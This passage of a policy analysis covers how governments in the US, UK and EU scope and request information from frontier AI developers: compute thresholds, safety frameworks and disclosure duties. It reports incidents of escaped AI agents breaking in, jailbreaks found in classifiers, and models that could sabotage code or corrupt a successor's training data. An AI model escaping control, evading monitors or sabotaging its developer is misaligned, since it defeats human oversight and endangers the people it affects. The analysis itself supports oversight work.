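Trump attributed the cancelled signing in May to the race with China, saying "we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to endanger that lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a company that submits to review ships later than one that doesn't, and they cite the AI policy specialist Neil Chilson, who noted that developers once released six models in three months. A statute would at least impose the same delay on American competitors, though not on a Chinese developer that stayed out of the American market. Frazier and Rozenshtein also see a drawback in having no settled process, because banks, utilities and other large customers may hesitate to use new models if they cannot tell how risky they are.

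Companies also worry about their secrets. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports, while auditors would see everything. This is reasonable, but it moves the risk of a leak to the auditors, who may also work for competitors. Ropes & Gray warns that information about software flaws that companies share with the government under the 2026 order could also come out in later lawsuits. A statute can deal with these risks better than an informal arrangement, by limiting who may see the material and punishing misuse.

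In the United States, a duty to publish may also count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. But in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because those reports forced them to take positions on contested matters. A developer could make a similar argument against publishing its view of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Test results and incident dates are closer to plain fact. Confidential reports to a regulator are probably legally safer still, since companies in many industries already file them.

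The opposite worry about speech is that officials could quietly demand changes to what a model tells its users. The Center for American Progress raises this danger about the secret framework and points to Trump's order against "woke AI". Developers could resist such demands more easily under a licensing law that let officials refuse a license only on listed safety grounds.

The hardest political fight has been over state law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted oversight of frontier AI. Developers would prefer one national set of rules to a growing number of state ones. The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, such as audits and incident reports,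 but would have left alone state laws on protecting children and on how people and businesses use AI.

Safety advocates objected that states would give up real protections for weaker ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups asked senators in a letter (ARI, 2026) for a federal minimum that states could build on, and for the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards.

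These critics have won on state law for now, since none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The change may lose Republican votes. The White House asked for a single national standard in March, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Britain and the fear of acting alone

The British government has relied on agreement, and UK AISI has no power to require a test. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which is cross-party, called for a change. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but lists what cooperation cannot guarantee: access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, and any action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

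The committee found ten gaps in British law, including no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also wants controls on how developers use models internally, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. Its reasoning is that a government answerable to Parliament, rather than a company, should decide how much risk the public has to bear.

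Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. As Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports, he argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British law could do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The government would rather seek international agreement through its 2027 G20 presidency, with a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The day before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called on developers to give independent researchers access to models before commercial release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

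Reynolds is right that Britain cannot control what companies do in California or Beijing, and the committee accepts that most advanced models come from firms outside British jurisdiction. But a testing law could cover only the models that companies want to sell in Britain, so it need not slow development anywhere. The more serious risk is that companies might then keep their models out of Britain. In 2024 Meta held back a version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by staying out.

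Even so, avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. The American export controls of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Claude Fable 5, although none of their governments had provoked the controls by passing a law. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials see new models before UK AISI did. A British law would not easily overcome such obstacles, because an American company is unlikely to defy its own government to satisfy a foreign one. It would help more when the company itself is reluctant to cooperate or would prefer not to report an incident.

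The two sides may be closer than they sound. The committee also wants an international convention, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. Parliament could begin with duties that developers already have elsewhere. A company that has to report serious incidents in the EU and California has little reason to leave Britain because it must report them there too. Reynolds's warning would apply more strongly to a right to test every model before release or to halt a launch.

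## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Whatever its legal basis, a government's request has to specify which developers and models it covers. Officials waste time on harmless models and small firms bear needless costs if the request covers too many, but a dangerous model may be missed if it covers too few. Governments use five tests, often together: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's abilities, its number of users, and an official's decision to designate it.

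Training compute is the usual starting point for deciding which models a law covers. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for ability but the most suitable criterion at present.

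### The current figures

The EU has two compute thresholds, the lower of which helps to identify general-purpose models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute was used to train it. When the Commission's guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the lower compute threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

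The higher threshold is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, classifies a model this way if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

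| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Broad abilities, indicated by more than 10^23 FLOP | None | The developer, subject to the Commission's enforcement |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None | The developer, but the Commission can also designate a model |
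| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | The developer |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | None | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

Both states count the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together over the previous calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents. Only those above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework. Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build on others' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,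 2026).

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. It also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years. These filings give officials a list of the companies they supervise, although a developer that underestimates its compute might not know it has to file.

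### A worked example

For a standard large language model, the Commission accepts this estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter needs per token, which are about two for the model to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

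Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, the model would normally count as a general-purpose model, but the Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk. It would also fall well below the American threshold.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would cross the EU threshold, even if training had not finished. But the model falls 4% below the threshold in California and New York, so neither state's law would treat it as a frontier model.

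A little more training could change both results. Another 10^24 FLOP would bring the smaller model up to the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and another 4 × 10^24 would bring the larger one up to the American threshold. The estimates are also rough. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so the smaller model's true figure could be above or below the EU threshold, anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

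Developers can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. By this method, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days and reach 10^26 in about 23.

### Is the European threshold too low or too high?

Many people think the EU's threshold is out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)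 cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the figure was still 10^25 in the July text.

Raising the compute threshold would remove models that are now far behind the leaders. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If these gains cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability to a third each year, one that first took 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 in just over two years. So the same threshold can be too low to pick out the most advanced models and too high to catch every dangerous one. If officials care mainly about new and poorly understood abilities, they should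 raise the threshold as the frontier moves. If they care about a particular harm, such as help with making a virus, raising it could exempt the models they are worried about.

The Act reduces the problem by letting a developer argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and meet all the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make the case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that the model poses none.

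### What the compute count misses

A developer can improve a model after its main training run, so SB 53 counts the compute that the same developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The EU's count also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards, but it excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a parent model used in distillation.

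In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, which picks up much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Someone could distil the 400-billion-parameter model in the example into a small one using, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model would fall below the systemic-risk threshold because the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count.

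New York originally tried to close this gap. An early version of its RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The first version to become law covered only distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. New York dropped the distillation clause, a useful protection, from the amended Act to bring its law closer to California's.

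The count also leaves out inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a single-pass system might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with more inference compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) makes the broader point that capabilities can rise significantly without expensive retraining.

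*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight for each. This would measure a model's ability better than training compute alone, but it would be awkward as a legal test because the developer knows only the training compute in advance, and each customer chooses how long to run the model. Regulators could use the maximum inference compute that the developer allows per task, but there is no such limit for a model that people run on their own machines.

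### Revenue, ability, users and designation

Lawmakers use revenue to decide which companies take on the heavier duties because this spares small companies the cost, and because accountants can check revenue figures. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, since a well-funded start-up could train a very powerful model before it sells anything. SB 53 would still require basic reports from that company, but no safety framework. California's legislators wrote in the Act that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future.

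New York's original test would have covered such a start-up. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* replaced this with the revenue test. The old test was better suited to catastrophic risk, because a company that can spend $100 million on training can presumably afford to write a safety framework.

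A test of ability comes closest to measuring the danger itself. But officials need the model, or honest results from its developer, to apply the test, and the model may do better later with better tools. Officials also have to choose between a fixed standard and a moving one. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises over time. A developer could therefore show that its new model is less capable than the leading ones, even if it is more useful to a criminal than the best model of two years earlier.

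The number of users matters most for harms that grow with a product's reach, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Annex XIII of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model, including its size, data and compute. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a threshold based on user numbers would not cover a model that only a few hackers use, and nobody registers the users of a downloaded copy.

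Designation can cover models that don't meet the numerical tests, including distilled ones. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but it first has to learn that the model exists and gather evidence. When it designates a model for its abilities, the developer has no systemic-risk duties for that model until it receives the decision. California has no equivalent to designation. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

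A sensible arrangement would use compute to decide which developers have to come forward and capability tests to decide which ones stay covered. Regulators could designate developers or models individually in exceptional cases. The EU's rules are closest to this arrangement.

### The secret American threshold

A developer can tell from the European and Californian rules whether they will cover a model it plans to train, but it cannot tell this from Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials.

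There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Foreign hackers could learn from the test questions which weaknesses American agencies know about. Developers that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the results less useful.

These reasons do not justify hiding everything. The order classified only the benchmarking process, but the administration also decided not to publish the wider framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) says the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

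Only a handful of companies attended that briefing. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models and that a few dominant firms will shape the rules in their own favor. Their complaint is partly about losing business, since many would be glad to avoid a federal review. But a company can't easily plan for a review without knowing whether its models qualify. The order lets developers ask officials about a model under development, which helps those that know whom to contact.

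The administration could publish the kinds of ability it measures, who may apply and how quickly officials must answer, while keeping the test questions and perhaps the passing score secret. It should also explain what happens to models that are dangerous in other ways. The order's test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not meet it.

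### Open-weight models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat open-weight models, which nobody can recall after publication, like any others. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, such as technical documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence bans commercial use or requires big companies to pay.

The American framework appears to exclude open-weight models, according to Nolan. That would reduce the burden on companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But it would also leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including them would not achieve much by itself, since a Chinese developer could decline a voluntary review. An American developer might agree to one, so excluding American open-weight models gives up a chance to review them.

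If a developer clearly rules out the use of its model in the EU, and a European company builds a product on it anyway, the European Commission normally treats that company as the model's provider. This gives regulators someone to hold responsible for some foreign models, although the company may know little about how the model was made. The rule doesn't cover people who download the weights for their own use.

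Someone who modifies a published model can also become its provider, but normally only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model in the example, that would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so most people who do it would fall outside the rules for providers.

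A lower compute threshold for open-weight models would cover more of them before publication, but it would also burden universities and small developers whose models pose little danger. Governments would do better to keep the general threshold and add a test of dangerous abilities for open-weight models that come close to it.

### Models kept inside the company

Many rules apply only after a developer releases a model, but Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in one of the 2026 break-ins by escaped agents.

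The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission narrows this gap by counting internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that runs part of a commercial service could be covered, but one that only helps researchers build its successor probably would not.

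A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU has a duty to manage the model's systemic risk from the main training run onward. A developer that keeps an equally capable model for its own research may not have that duty, even though the danger during training and testing is the same.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act go further, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, and large frontier developers have to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But a start-up below the revenue threshold has no such duty, and if it keeps its model private, it does not have to publish the basic report either.

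The American framework is weaker on internal use. It offers a review of up to 30 days before release, and officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before officials saw it, and officials might never see a model that the company didn't intend to release.

Developers train many experimental models and discard most of them, so they could fairly object to a review of every internal version. A government could instead apply its rules only when a developer begins a training run above the compute threshold, or first gives a model of that size access to the company's own systems. Few companies can afford such runs, so officials would have a manageable number to follow.

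## Asking for transparency

AI developers already document much of what a government might want to know about their models. But a developer can publish hundreds of pages and still leave officials unable to tell how dangerous a model is. What officials learn depends on which documents they request, who may read them and how precisely they word their questions.

### What a developer can disclose

A useful safety framework states which abilities would cause concern, how and how often the company will test for them, and what it will do about each result. It also names the people who decide and anyone who can overrule them. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, has a fairly concrete threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021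 could provide. People could argue about what counts as "meaningful", but a tester would know roughly what to measure.

A system card describes one model at its release. It should give the exact version tested, the conditions and results of each important test (including bad results), the model's known limits, and the safeguards in place. A card can soon be out of date because developers keep adjusting models and safeguards after launch.

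In a risk report, a company assesses all of its models at a given time, including unreleased ones, and argues that the remaining danger is or isn't acceptable. The reader needs to see the evidence on both sides and know what finding would change the company's conclusion.

Technical documentation is for specialists. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how each model was designed, trained and tested, and to show the AI Office this record if it asks. Companies that build products on a model get a different version, which explains what the model can and cannot do.

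The Act also requires a public summary of the training data. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* describes the Commission's template for this summary as an overview of the data that lists the main collections. The summary mostly helps authors and publishers who want to know if a developer used their work. A safety official would rather know whether the developer removed dangerous material, such as instructions for making a virus more infectious, and how it checked that the filter worked. The official would probably have to ask for that separately.

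Finally, a developer can disclose which models it uses for its own work, how much they do without supervision and who monitors them, though these details are harder to check than the other disclosures.

### What safety frameworks commit developers to

Governments rely heavily on safety frameworks, so it matters how much companies have promised in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

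One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it leaves the subject out, 50% if it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage is close to the best possible. One researcher scored the first three headings and a second scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores, with quotations, so a company can dispute any score.

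Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%. So the companies could do much better without inventing new provisions, especially on governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median was 20%.

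Much of the problem is vague wording. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" to protect its models from theft, and scored 0% on the subject. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on it, named its encryption standards and scored 74%. Naver promised to repeat its risk evaluations every three months, or sooner if a model's performance rose sixfold, while most companies gave no regular schedule. xAI wrote in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company free to do nothing in almost any circumstances.

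Companies can also weaken the wording of their commitments over time. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, released in August, xAI said that it "may" do so, and it dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

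Low scores do not prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks. A careful company that writes little would score below one that promises a lot and does none of it. They also gave credit for having a process, whether or not it was good. The standard was deliberately ambitious for such a young industry. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

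Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Both count other safety work, such as research and system cards. The scores are also dated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had assessed and removed its promise to pause development even if competitors did not, but it explained the change at length, so outsiders can judge its reasons.

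A government that asks for "a safety framework" may therefore get one that commits the developer to very little. California's law can even encourage this, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" a measure. Officials would do better to list what a framework must specify, such as the thresholds, the testing schedule and who can stop a release, and to ask for an explanation whenever the developer weakens a commitment.

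### Who should see what

Publishing everything could help rivals and attackers, but outsiders can't find a company's mistakes if they can't see the evidence. Giving different readers different versions would resolve much of this conflict. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. Publishing the general training approach will rarely help an attacker, but details of a particular classifier might. They recommend publishing high-level summaries and sending the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders through the secure channels that auditors already use.

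This division would suit most requests:

| Document | The public | The regulator, in confidence | Vetted outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds, planned responses, decision-makers, reasons for changes | Security details | Records that show whether the company follows it |
| System card | Version, main test results, known limits, types of safeguard | Dangerous test questions and answers, weaknesses not yet fixed | The model and test materials, to repeat key results |
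| Risk report | Conclusions and the main reasons for them | The full evidence | The full evidence, with freedom to publish an opinion |
| Technical documentation | A basic description | Design, training process, compute, test records | What firms that build on the model need to use it safely |
| Training-data summary | Main sources and types of data | How the developer filtered dangerous material | Samples for checking the filter |
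| Account of internal deployment | Types of work, general safeguards | Degree of autonomy, access, failures of monitoring | The monitoring systems, to look for gaps |

Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave vetted government testers at CAISI and UK AISI access to unpublished versions of their classifiers. The testers found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing those versions would have given attackers access to them too.

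Confidential disclosure also has drawbacks. A regulator may lack the staff to read what it receives, or may prefer to avoid a fight with an important company, and the public would not know. Letting outside evaluators publish their opinions offers some protection, but developers have been slow to allow it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

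Leaks are also a danger, so a government that asks for secrets needs rules for protecting them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained for formal proceedings, unless the rules provide otherwise. The main exception protects the accused company's right to defend itself. Once the Commission has notified the company of its preliminary findings, named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, including documents from other firms. They must not work for the company or pass on what they read. The Commission can also require firms to mark the parts of their documents that they consider secret. If officials question these markings, firms are discouraged from marking everything confidential.

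### Duties in California and the EU

Most of the documents that California's SB 53 requires are public. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous-capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. This would make it harder for a developer to drop a threshold quietly, as xAI did.

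Every frontier developer has to publish a report with each new model, stating its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. A system card that contains all this meets these requirements. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

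Besides reporting critical safety incidents, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

The EU's code of practice gives more to the regulator and less to the public. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each new model with systemic risk, a model report, generally without redactions. In the report, the company justifies its decision to release the model and describes the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company also provides test results and describes how it has used the model, including to develop other models. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them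 would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

Journalists and researchers will usually learn more from California's public disclosures, while officials can more easily get the supporting evidence under the EU's system. Both systems rely mainly on documents that developers prepare for the purpose, so officials also need the power to request more information when those documents don't answer their questions.

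### Article 91 step by step

In the EU, that power comes from the European Commission's *Article 91*, the part of the AI Act on requests for information from providers of general-purpose models. The procedure is short:

1. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any formal request. This step is optional, and can settle a misunderstanding or help officials learn what records exist.
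2. The Commission sends the request. It can ask for the documentation that the Act already requires the provider to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying.
3. In the request, the Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It also has to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
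4. The provider or its representative answers. A lawyer can do this on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work. The Act does not set a fixed deadline, so officials can allow a few days for a simple fact and longer for a large set of records.

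If a company does not answer the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine the company for failing to respond (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Requiring officials to state the purpose of a request protects companies from open-ended searches for wrongdoing. It also helps officials, because writing down which duty they are checking makes them more likely to notice when a question will not show whether the company has met that duty.

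### How the Commission has used its power

The Commission could start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests later that month. Article 91 is the Act's provision for such requests, though press reports do not name it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that developers of some of the most advanced models had received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

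The Commission did not send these questions to some leading developers because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. That is a sensible way to save effort if the dialogue produces answers as specific as a formal request would.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission required more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. Many developers had published training-data summaries with little detail, or none at all. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. In this case, a duty to publish was not enough, and officials needed a way to follow up.

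On 1 September the Commission confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

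In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins by escaped agents, according to the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It is unclear whether it used a formal request this time. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. A company could use that doubt to resist, since the Commission can demand only what it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Officials could still ask for the facts that determine whether the Act applies, such as whether the escaped model was an early version of one the company planned to sell.

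By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has got some answers, but it is too early to tell whether its requests have made any model safer. Outsiders will find that hard to judge unless the Commission publishes at least a summary of what it learned.

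### Models at work inside the company

The October questions concerned models under internal testing, but models that help with a company's research carry risks too. A compromised or badly behaved model could put security holes in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data. The Californian and European duties touch on internal use but leave much of a report's content to the developer.

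Charnock and colleagues try to fill in the detail by focusing on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, writing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Customers may use the same model, but inside the company it can access things that no customer can. A rule limited to models that the company keeps entirely to itself would not cover this internal use.

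Their proposal has four parts: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safety measures it applies, and who governs their use. For example, a developer would state how long its models typically work without human direction, in seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would also report whether it has tried to get a model past its own monitoring. Developers that find the full list too much could start with four questions:

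- Which worrying behaviours do you monitor for, and what will you do if you see them?
- How far do your internal models' abilities differ from those of your public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to your training process does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is the best of these because its answer is a number. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, a regulator would know that the models were working with much less supervision, regardless of the company's stated policy. The second half of the question matters too, since an engineer who approves a thousand changes in an afternoon has not really reviewed them.

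Developers have several objections. A report on how much computing power goes to internal models could reveal a company's strategy and might push its rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public rounded figures and sending the details to a regulator. A company that does not want to reveal that two models are related can tell the regulator at once and the public later. Charnock and colleagues also argue that most of the cost would come from setting up the first report, because developers already run many of the tests and have to prepare quarterly summaries for California.

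The risk of embarrassment is harder to remove. A company that expects to publish whatever it finds may stop looking for problems. Confidential reviews reduce that temptation, although a regulator may still dislike the results. A developer may also point to a competitor's weaker practices to defend its own. Charnock and colleagues think the benefit of finding weaknesses early outweighs these risks. That seems right for reports to a regulator but less certain for public ones.

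Under one proposal, developers would write a new report after every significant change in how they use their models internally, and at least every 90 days. A system card would be a convenient place for this report, but it would leave out models that are never released. The 90-day limit matters because a company might otherwise never decide that a change was significant. To limit the work, a developer whose risks had hardly changed could mostly confirm its previous report.

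The weakest point is accuracy, because outsiders cannot test an internal model as they can a public one, and a developer could understate what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues believe that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That is too optimistic when a truthful answer might delay a valuable project and nobody else can see the evidence. Letting outsiders examine the model is a better safeguard, and it is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

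### A question with a checkable answer

Even a regulator with strong powers can waste them on a loose question. Suppose it tells a developer: "Describe your safety testing." The company can truthfully reply that it tests its models extensively with internal and external experts, and the regulator has learned almost nothing. For an invented model, Model M, a better request would be:

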